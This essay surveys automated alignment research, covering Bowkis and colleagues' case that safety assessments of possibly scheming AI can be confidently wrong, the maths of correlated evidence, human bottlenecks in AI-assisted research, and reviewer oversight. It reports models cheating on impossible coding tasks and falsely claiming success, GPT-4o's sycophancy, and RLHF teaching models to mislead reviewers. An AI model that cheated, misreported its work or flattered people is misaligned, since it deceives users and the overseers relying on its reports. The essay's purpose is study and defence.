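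The researchers caution that their results apply to behaviour that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that these measurements are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. They didn't test whether the improvements survive long further training, and the methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. An agent also can't work on a failure that nobody has discovered, because there is no score to raise. The researchers propose training a model to forecast undiscovered failures from the failures of earlier systems, which would give researchers an idea of what to measure next.

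### The argument that safety is harder to score

Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because of the argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Bowkis and colleagues focus on what they call an *overall safety assessment*, which all the smaller results have to support. It estimates the probability that a new AI system is not *scheming* (strategically pursuing a hidden goal).

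They imagine each generation of AI agents helping to assess the next, more capable one, and assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research. Even then, they think the assessment could be confident but wrong, for five reasons that build on one another.

Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful system would do serious harm, because finding out for certain would mean giving it a real opportunity to do so. Researchers have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Companies also observe how their models behave with enormous numbers of users. That is direct evidence about today's models in everyday situations, but a stronger model with a chance to gain something important might act differently.

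Connecting the proxy to the property therefore takes judgment. Some of this judgment is easy to miss because the task looks well defined. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret the result. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that might reveal to the model that it is being tested. The code would run without errors, and a human reviewer might not think to check the file name because a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake.

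People then have to combine the pieces of evidence, which is hard because no one has an experiment that could settle the matter alone. They could reduce their reading by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its judgment about what was important.

Mistakes in that process may go unseen. Training agents on reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and agents may produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each piece. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Researchers were able to detect the cheating in these tests, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are easy to catch. They expect errors to become harder to catch as the tasks get harder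 to check, which is plausible, but these tests can't establish it.

Finally, researchers may have no safe chance to learn from failure. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without endangering anyone. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Much of the argument depends on this last premise, which in turn depends on how failures arrive. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before, bad assessments might first cause small, visible harms, and researchers could correct their methods. The other premises would still make assessments unreliable in that case, but the errors would be much less dangerous. If a system instead behaves well until it can do great damage, researchers would get no such warning.

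### How ten good results can prove very little

Combining evidence may sound like bookkeeping, so it is worth working through an example. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new system is safe and all rely on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. Suppose each study has an 80 percent chance of a positive result if the system is safe and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. One positive result then favours "safe" by 2 to 1. If the studies are independent, ten positive results favour it by

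(0.8 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, every study comes out positive whether or not the system is safe. The probability of ten positive results is then

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.286 if the system is safe
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.200 if it is not

Together, the ten results favour "safe" by only about 1.4 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.1 percent using the first calculation and 41 percent using the second. In both cases, every study could be competent and honestly reported.

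The chance of a shared failure doesn't have to be anywhere near 20 percent to matter. The table shows how strongly a run of positive results favours "safe":

| Chance that the shared theory fails | 3 studies, all positive | 10 studies, all positive | 20 studies, all positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 to 1 | 98 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 1% | 7.0 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
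| 20% | 2.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

In every row but the first, twenty positive results are weaker evidence than ten, because even a safe system should fail some of these studies. Ten or twenty positive results with no negative ones start to suggest that the studies can't produce a negative result. Eight positive results and two negative ones would favour "safe" by about 28 to 1, since the negative ones would show that the shared theory had not broken the studies in this way.

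Real errors are rarely this simple. A wrong theory might affect only some of the studies, or make a positive result more likely but not certain, and less evidence would then be lost. But if agents could produce hundreds of studies a week, people would be tempted to judge the evidence by counting papers, and the example shows why that could be misleading.

Adding studies that rely on different assumptions helps much more than adding studies of the same kind. If five of the ten studies rest on one theory and five on another, and each theory has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, ten positive results favour "safe" by about 4.9 to 1. With ten unrelated theories, the ratio is about 121 to 1. To choose such studies, someone has to work out what could make the existing ones fail together.

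The 20 percent chance is also a judgment. The ten studies can't supply it, because they all assume the theory is true, and some shared assumptions will go unnoticed. The AI systems that do the research share training data and methods, and the people who review it share habits of thought. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, versions of Claude proposed the training methods, monitored the agents for cheating, invented the audit scenarios and judged the answers. The results may still be right, but the checks are less independent than they appear.

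### Why mathematics needs less judgment here

Mathematicians also risk a shared mistake. Every Lean proof relies on Lean's *kernel*, the small program that does the final checking, so a bug there could affect all of them at once. In 2026, people using AI models found several such bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean's developers responded by letting anyone recheck a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them and, under close human supervision, proved that the kernel's logic could not accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

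That proof doesn't rule out bugs in the software that turns the kernel's code into a running program. The developers therefore wrote a second version in another programming language. It relies on different software, and the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used the first of these new kernels when they hurried to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Writing two versions applies the ten-theories remedy, and it works because the developers can say exactly what each kernel depends on.

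The papers in OpenAI's release depend on one another too, but those dependencies are explicit. When the sign error was found, the company could see which two other manuscripts relied on the faulty one. Leech and colleagues note that the proof for a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether equations have solutions in fractions, rests on two other new results from the same release. If either result is wrong, readers will know that the proof needs to be rechecked. Safety studies, by contrast, can be linked by an assumption that is not written down in any of them.

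Mistaken definitions also tend to do different harm in mathematics and in safety research. An error in a mathematical statement often makes the theorem false, so the search for a proof fails and somebody investigates, whereas an error in a safety measure often makes the test easier to pass. If a benchmark for deception counts only outright lies, a model that misleads people with half-truths scores better than it should, and the researchers have less reason to recheck the benchmark.

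OpenAI could also leave problems out. The model made no progress on more than 3,600 of the 4,000, and the company could publish the rest without discussing those. A developer that wants to release a particular AI system needs a judgment about that system. It can decide not to release it, but it can't substitute a different question that has a provable answer. And if a mathematical paper turns out to be wrong, its authors can withdraw it the next day with little harm done.

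These differences leave room for many scored problems in alignment research, including problems that train the judgment itself. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects and seeing whether they reach conclusions that later work confirmed. They would also test agents on predicting groups of related events, where treating each event as independent lowers the score. In another proposal, an agent would condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could check. The score would be how well a second agent, seeing only the condensed version, could predict the original conclusions. That would reward an accurate summary, but if all the original studies shared a false assumption, even an accurate summary would repeat it. Debate might help people find such an assumption, although it has trouble with related errors.

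Finished projects are also limited as test questions, because researchers can use them only after somebody has established the answer. A test drawn from the history of physics could include the aether because an experiment eventually counted against it. But researchers would have no answer key for testing an agent on the mistakes that everyone in alignment research is making now.

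## How large is the human share, and can people supply it?

People had to choose the failures and read through the benchmarks before Chen and colleagues' agents could start, and faster agents would not have shortened that work. As machines speed up the rest of a project, the human part takes up a larger share of the total time.

### Five percent of the hours

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967. Some steps in a program have to run one after another, so adding processors speeds up only the other steps. The same formula, now known as *Amdahl's law*, works for people and machines. If people keep a share *h* of the original hours and machines do the rest *s* times faster, then

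speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Suppose a research project used to take 2,000 hours and people still do 5 percent of the work, or 100 hours. If machines do the other 1,900 hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 19 hours. The project now takes 119 hours, so it runs about 17 times faster.

| Share of hours people keep | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Limit with instant machines |
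|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The 100 hours of human work made up 5 percent of the old project and make up 84 percent of the new one. Doubling the machines' speed again would save less than 10 hours, while halving the human work would save 50.

The formula optimistically assumes that automation creates no new work for people. If someone has to spend another 100 hours reviewing what the machines did, the project takes 219 hours and the speed-up falls from 17 times to 9 times. *Augment Engineering* (2026), which proposes a way of combining AI tools at work, treats human review between one tool and the next as a minimum that automation cannot remove. But a company can lower that minimum by reviewing fewer of these handovers and accepting more risk.

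### What AI companies have measured

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code at the time.

The 88 percent is a share of changes, not of the original hours, so it can't go straight into Amdahl's formula. Suppose 100 changes used to take five hours each, and a person still works on 88 of them. If each of the 88 takes the person ten minutes, human work takes about 3 percent of the original hours, and the whole job could in principle run 34 times faster. If each takes two hours, human work takes 35 percent, and the job could run less than three times faster.

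The overall pace is better evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI has automated some components of it. But a few weeks later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both claims could be true if each new improvement takes more work than the last, because AI's help might then keep progress steady without speeding it up.

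OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

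High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, but it may be a major part of research, since a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. The company expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of their effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a separate limit, which would remain even if people did none of the work.

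Measured gains on whole tasks have been smaller than AI's coding speed might suggest. METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a follow-up with later tools, developers from the first study took about 18 percent less time, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each follow-up estimate includes no change. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, and that the speedup may have been much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. The tools used in the follow-up are also about a year old now.

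### Can people rearrange the work?

Economists have a similar argument about whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps *weak links* because slow progress on them limits everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to historical evidence. In their preliminary results, automation raises output by only 4 percent in 2040 and by 19 percent in 2060, compared with a world where growth doesn't speed up.

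Many AI researchers expect much faster growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that Jones assumes production requires a fixed set of tasks. Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, while the fastest scenario Jones considers reaches 13 percent.

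The objection also applies to Amdahl's law, because people can sometimes change the work to avoid the slow step. A researcher might once have spent a week choosing the most promising of 50 experiments. If agents can run all 50 overnight, the researcher doesn't need to choose. OpenAI did something like this with its 4,000 mathematical problems.

But that worked because a proof is comparatively easy to check. If there is no automatic way to score the 50 experiments, a person has to read 50 results instead of one, and the human share grows. Having machines make many attempts can replace a person's choice of what to try much more easily than it can replace their judgment of the results.

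### When qualities multiply

Amdahl's law is about time, and it assumes that people do their part as well as before. The economist Michael Kremer studied the effect of quality in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on the quality of each task *multiplied* together:

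output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Each *q* runs from 0 to 1, so one task done very badly ruins the product however good the rest are. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Adding up scores for separate parts would make both look fairly competent.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, ask what happens when machines take over some of the tasks and the worker has more time for the others. A small example shows the effect. A planner has eight hours to write a transit study in four parts: a ridership forecast, a cost estimate, a site survey and a recommendation. Each hour spent on a part removes half of its remaining faults, so its quality after *t* hours is 1 − (½)ᵗ. Two hours on each part gives a quality of 0.75 for each and 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 for the study. The table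 shows the quality of the whole study when a machine does some of the parts and the planner divides the eight hours among the others:

| Parts the machine does | If the machine's quality is 0.75 | If the machine's quality is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The weaker machine is no better than the hurried planner, but using it for two parts still helps because the planner then has time to do the other two properly. Giving it a third part makes the study worse. So whether to automate a part depends on which other parts the machine already does, which is one of Gans and Goldfarb's main results.

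With the better machine, the planner should keep exactly one part, and that part matters more than before. Improving it by 0.1 would have added about 0.04 to the original study, but adds almost 0.09 when the other three parts have a quality of 0.95. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that this is why workers' income can rise under partial automation.

The example assumes that extra time makes the planner's work better, which may not hold for judgment. A planner who doesn't know what the city needs may write as poor a recommendation in eight hours as in two. If the recommendation's quality stays at 0.5, the study can't score above 0.5 even if the machines do their parts perfectly. In real work, a weak part usually does less damage than in Kremer's model, since an ugly map doesn't make a transit study worthless. But an essential part limits the quality of the whole study, even if it takes only 5 percent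 of the hours.

### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb propose a way to decide which part people should keep. They divide a decision into *prediction*, which estimates what is likely to happen, and *judgment*, which determines how good or bad each possible result would be. AI makes prediction cheaper, which they argue makes judgment more valuable.

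Suppose a controller has to decide whether the last bus of the night should wait for a late train. Waiting delays everyone already on the bus, while leaving might strand somebody at the station until morning. If the controller considers stranding someone *k* times as bad as the delay, and the chance that someone on the train needs the bus is *p*, the bus should wait whenever

*p* × *k* > 1

Without a forecast, the controller knows only that 20 percent of late trains carry such a passenger. The bus should always wait if *k* is above 5 and never wait if it is below 5, so a rough judgment of *k* is enough. Suppose a program uses ticket sales to forecast *p* for each train. If *k* is 10, the bus should wait whenever *p* is above 10 percent, and if *k* is 20, whenever *p* is above 5 percent. On a night when the forecast is 7 percent, the controller needs to know which value of *k* is right, so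 the better forecast makes a more exact judgment useful.

This division suits the transit agency's scheme, where the trips are predictions and the weight of five is a judgment. But it makes the human part look simpler than it is, because being stranded is worse on a freezing night, for a child, or when there are no taxis. Ten such yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, and *k* might differ in every one. The controller can write a simpler rule, which will sometimes be wrong, or judge each case individually, which takes more time.

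Someone also has to think of the options. The company could pay for a taxi and let the bus leave on time, but that option doesn't follow from the forecast or the value of *k*.

### People and a model answer the same questions

Even if the human share is small, people may or may not improve on what a machine can do alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some asked for facts, some required reading a long text, some were very hard exam questions, and some asked whether a person or an AI system was being deceptive. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. Three to five people also answered each question, drawn from more than 420 recruited online.

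The researchers set aside one source of questions because the model got almost all of them right, and used 40 percent of the remaining questions to tune the method. On the other 952 questions, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9 percent. A program then chose between the two answers to each question, mainly by comparing how confident the model and the people were. Its choices were right 69.3 percent of the time.

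That gain is about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect this small, so it can't show that the people helped.

On 8.9 percent of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing correctly between them could have added nearly nine points to the model's score. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on the deception questions its confidence predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance. The program used the model's answer at least 93 percent of the time, and asking people more often would mostly have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

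### Sending people the uncertain fifth

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the people's job easier on questions where the model was least confident. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's own answer was right. Where the model was wrong, and a human check would be most useful, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

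In another version, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered those it was confident about. People got the rest, about a fifth of the subtasks on average. The model then combined everything into a final answer. This comes close to the hope that machines can do most of the pieces while people judge a few, and the results depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Change in accuracy, in points |
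|---|---|
| Reading a long text (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Very hard exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sources) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

Splitting helped when a question consisted of fairly separate smaller ones. On the deception questions, the model split up the wrong thing. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never got the question they were there to answer. This failure differs from the one in Ought's experiments with factored cognition, where judges lacked the context they needed.

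People may have contributed little to the largest gain, which was on QuALITY. The model sent them only 0.5 percent of the subtasks. They could also override its other answers, but unless they did that often, most of the improvement probably came from the model working through the question in pieces.

All these figures are very uncertain. The 122 questions came from eight sources, an average of about 15 each, so one question can change a source's result by six or seven points. GPT-5-mini was also a small model, and the participants were not experts. A chemist might have done much better on the science questions, but current models would leave fewer mistakes for anyone to correct.

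*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, draws on many more experiments and points the same way. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to lose when the task was to make a decision and to gain when it was to create something. It also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, so it matters a great deal which part of a task people get.

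### Rating the parts or giving the verdict

Some of the oldest evidence on how to divide judgment between people and machines suggests that people should assess the parts and machines should combine them. Many people would instead give experts the final verdict, because they think machines can measure the parts but only a person can weigh them together.

In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn studied three pathologists who examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was usually fatal at the time. The pathologists rated nine features of each sample and then gave an overall rating of the disease's severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived. But a formula that Einhorn fitted to the nine separate ratings predicted survival to some extent. The pathologists had recorded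 useful information and then lost it when they combined it. However, they were rating severity, which isn't quite the same as predicting survival.

Robyn Dawes found the same pattern elsewhere in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One of his examples was a committee that admitted psychology students to the University of Oregon. Its ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A formula fitted to the students' test scores, earlier grades and the quality of their previous college reached 0.38 on new cases. Giving the three measures equal weight raised the correlation to 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and at rating it, but worse than a formula at combining the results, since a formula at least uses the same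 weights every time.

These findings count against the view that integration must stay human. They are compatible with the medical rubric results, where adding up criteria did badly and a single overall mark did better, for two reasons. Einhorn knew how long each patient had lived and could fit his formula to that, whereas the rubric weights weren't fitted to any comparable outcome. Also, tissue samples don't change in response to the formula, but a model in training learns to write whatever raises its score.

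Checking whether equal weights work requires outcomes, even though fitting them doesn't. Dawes could tell that they worked only because he had the professors' later ratings. A transit agency could check its ridership forecasts by collecting old ones and counting the passengers who eventually came, but it has no record of which past plans produced a good city.

When there is no outcome to predict, people can still divide a judgment so that each group judges what it is qualified to judge. Dawes described a dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a more effective bullet and critics feared worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate each available bullet for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. The city's representatives chose how much weight to give each factor, and a formula combined the weights with the ratings.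 This process identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously. The formula couldn't prove that the weights were right, but everyone could see them.

A person should also be able to overrule the formula in unusual cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that very reliably predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. But people tend to see such exceptions everywhere, and if they overrule the formula too often, they lose its advantage.

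### The operator who no longer operates

All this assumes that experts stay good at judging. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can erode skills that operators still need. Designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching the machines and taking over when something goes wrong. But an operator who rarely controls the plant gets out of practice, and the situations that require taking over are unusual and demand more skill than routine operation.

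Bainbridge noted that operators lose context as well as practice. In some plants, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who steps in suddenly has no time for that. A reviewer who joins a project only to approve its conclusion similarly doesn't know what the person who did the work knows, such as which results were fragile and which alternatives failed.

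Where the human steps fall therefore matters. Suppose three of a job's 12 steps need a person, who takes 15 minutes to catch up each time they return to the job. If the three steps are consecutive, catching up takes 15 minutes in total, but if they are scattered, it takes 45. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the steps AI performs in real jobs tend to be consecutive, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. A thin interface may therefore need to be confined to a few places as well as small.

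Recent evidence from medicine supports Bainbridge's worry about practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

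People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. Among those who had the assistant, participants who asked it for explanations as well as code did better on the quiz.

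Better machines also make the reviewer's job harder by making errors rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI work behave the same way, fewer bad results get through as the machine improves: reviewers would miss 350 of 5,000 errors, but only 30 of 100. Each error would still be more likely to get past the reviewer, which is a serious problem if a single one can do great harm.

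Reviewers can also adapt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have stopped approving every small step and started watching for signs of trouble. That may be a better use of attention, though the figures don't measure how many mistakes they caught.

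Reviewers also have more to read, as arXiv's moderators found. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. If reviewers spend less time on each result as a consequence, they get less of the context that Bainbridge thought they needed.

Some of this can be fixed. Bainbridge suggested regular practice at manual control, and a laboratory could likewise have its researchers do some projects without AI. She thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Practice reduces the time saved, since those hours also count toward the human share.

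An organisation can also test its reviewers. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they find. A software company could similarly plant bugs in AI-written code to measure what share its reviewers catch. Such a test can only cover the kinds of mistakes that somebody already knows how to make.

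## Does the split let a machine work without a model of people?

Even alert reviewers with plenty of time can approve bad work if the system that produced it has learned what they like. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people would want after careful thought from the procedures used to find that out, such as showing reviewers a design and asking whether they approve. A system with a good model of the procedure can satisfy it without giving people what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant hoped machines could instead do tasks that require no such model, because people's approval would then be better evidence that the results were good.

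### How much approval is worth

Suppose 10 percent of the transit designs a system produces are good, and 90 percent of the good ones look good to reviewers. If the system has no information about the reviewers, its bad designs please them only by accident, say 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 good ones and 45 bad ones look good, so

chance that a good-looking design is good = 90 ÷ (90 + 45) ≈ 0.67

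Now suppose the system has learned to please reviewers, and 60 percent of its bad designs look good. That makes 540 bad designs instead of 45, so the chance falls to

90 ÷ (90 + 540) ≈ 0.14

The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but when the system has learned to please them, their approval raises the chance that a design is good from 10 percent to only 14 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, and whose rising marks show less and less about what the student knows.

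The calculation assumes that both systems produce good designs equally often. A system that understands people might produce more of them, but 57 percent of its designs would have to be good, up from 10 percent, before an approved design was as likely to be good as one from the ignorant system.

Mechanical tests help no matter what the system has learned about people, because reviewers' tastes don't affect the results. If tests catch 600 of the 900 bad designs and pass every good one, and 60 percent of the remaining bad designs look good, the chance that a design that looks good is good rises from 0.14 to 0.33. But the 180 bad designs that still get through have flaws that only people could have caught.

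Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. Before the launch, the company tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The model flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The user trial measured much the same thing that the new reward had encouraged, so a good result was weak evidence that the model behaved well. The testers' unease was probably more independent of the training, and OpenAI now thinks it should have paid more attention to it.

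Kumar and Garrabrant also think a system without a human model would make programming errors less dangerous. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, the system will pursue the opposite of what they intended. That would be much worse if the goal were about what people want than if it were about solving puzzles.

### How information about people gets back in

A machine given only checkable parts can still learn about people through the specification, repeated revision, or the score.

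A specification describes something people want, so it reveals something about them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. A transit brief contains far more. Trip records show when people travel, and the extra weight on some passengers' trips shows what officials value. Most of this does little harm to the audit, because a designer needs to know when people travel to design a good system. Examples of approved plans are riskier, since they show what reviewers like as well as what works. The builders could supply only rules, but then they would probably forget to include something that matters.

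Revision can bring information about people back into the system even if the specification contains none. Suppose reviewers complain that a design leaves one district without a bus. The builders adjust the system, and its next design gives the district a single bus at five in the morning, which makes the map look complete. If the builders keep rejecting designs with visible faults and adjusting the system, they may end up with one that produces faults reviewers don't see, even though nobody set out to teach it about reviewers.

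Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop* pressure, because it comes from people who revise the system from outside. They worry more about *in-loop* pressure, where the system's own optimisation pushes its outputs towards human approval. In-loop pressure is stronger partly because training can adjust a model many thousands of times, while people might revise the whole system a few dozen times.

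The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of a related difference, between using a test to reject systems and training systems to pass it. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI system, and 10 percent of them produce an aligned one, meaning one that tries to do what people intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned systems and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every system that fails and tries another idea at random, a system that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains systems to pass the test, and a tiny adjustment is enough to make a misaligned one pass, training will probably find that adjustment and the chance stays at about 10 percent.

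The post compares this to giving a million pounds to a French speaker. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, those who succeed probably speak French. But if you put the sentence on a poster and wait around the corner, anyone can look up the translation before reaching you.

Real revision falls between these cases, because builders use each failure to decide what to try next. Even if they chose at random, a long run of rejections would be a warning. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had models attempt maths problems repeatedly and an automatic checker mark the attempts. Human experts then reviewed solutions that had passed and judged 28 percent of them wrong on problems where the checker had passed something within two attempts, 35 percent where that took three or four, and 49 percent where it took five to eight. This can happen without the models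 learning anything about the checker, because right answers are rarer on harder problems. Builders who have rejected seven designs should therefore be more suspicious if the eighth passes.

Scores can also carry information about people into training, where the pressure is strongest. Medical rubrics and maintainers' written standards do this, but even a simple program can imitate human judgment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, noticed that code reviewers usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' opinions, almost as high as the 0.63 between reviewers. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49. By these figures, the easy tests were a better model of the reviewers than correctness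 was, even though no person took part in the scoring.

After training, reviewers approved the model's programs 14 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more likely to be right. The share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted rose by 18 points. These figures may exaggerate the effect. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training had cut off the end of about a third of the programming problems. In a companion experiment, the model answered questions about stories but usually saw too little of the story to know the answer. When the critics supplied the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the model stopped gaming the reward. The critics didn't repeat the programming experiment or the human reviews, and they accept that training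 on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

An AI judge can have the same biases as people, but more strongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language model judges favoured flattering answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people favoured them about half the time. Replacing human reviewers with such a judge could therefore teach a model to flatter people more than they would like.

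### Shah's objections and Garrabrant's replies

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, thinks that avoiding human models sacrifices too much usefulness. An AI system could behave in a huge number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so 20 bits pick out one behaviour from about a million. A rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few bits. Shah argues that the most useful systems will have so much of this information that they are bound to understand people well. Developers who avoided human models would therefore build less useful systems than their competitors. Shah expects the approach to matter only if one developer is far ahead of the rest or governments coordinate closely.

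Shah and Garrabrant discussed this question in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation that Bensinger (2021) transcribed and edited. Garrabrant said that an AI system might do enough good with science and engineering alone, for example by helping to invent reliable brain scanning. Garrabrant put only a small probability on this and had no detailed plan, but argued that the approach deserved more attention because so few researchers were working on it. Shah guessed that relying on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

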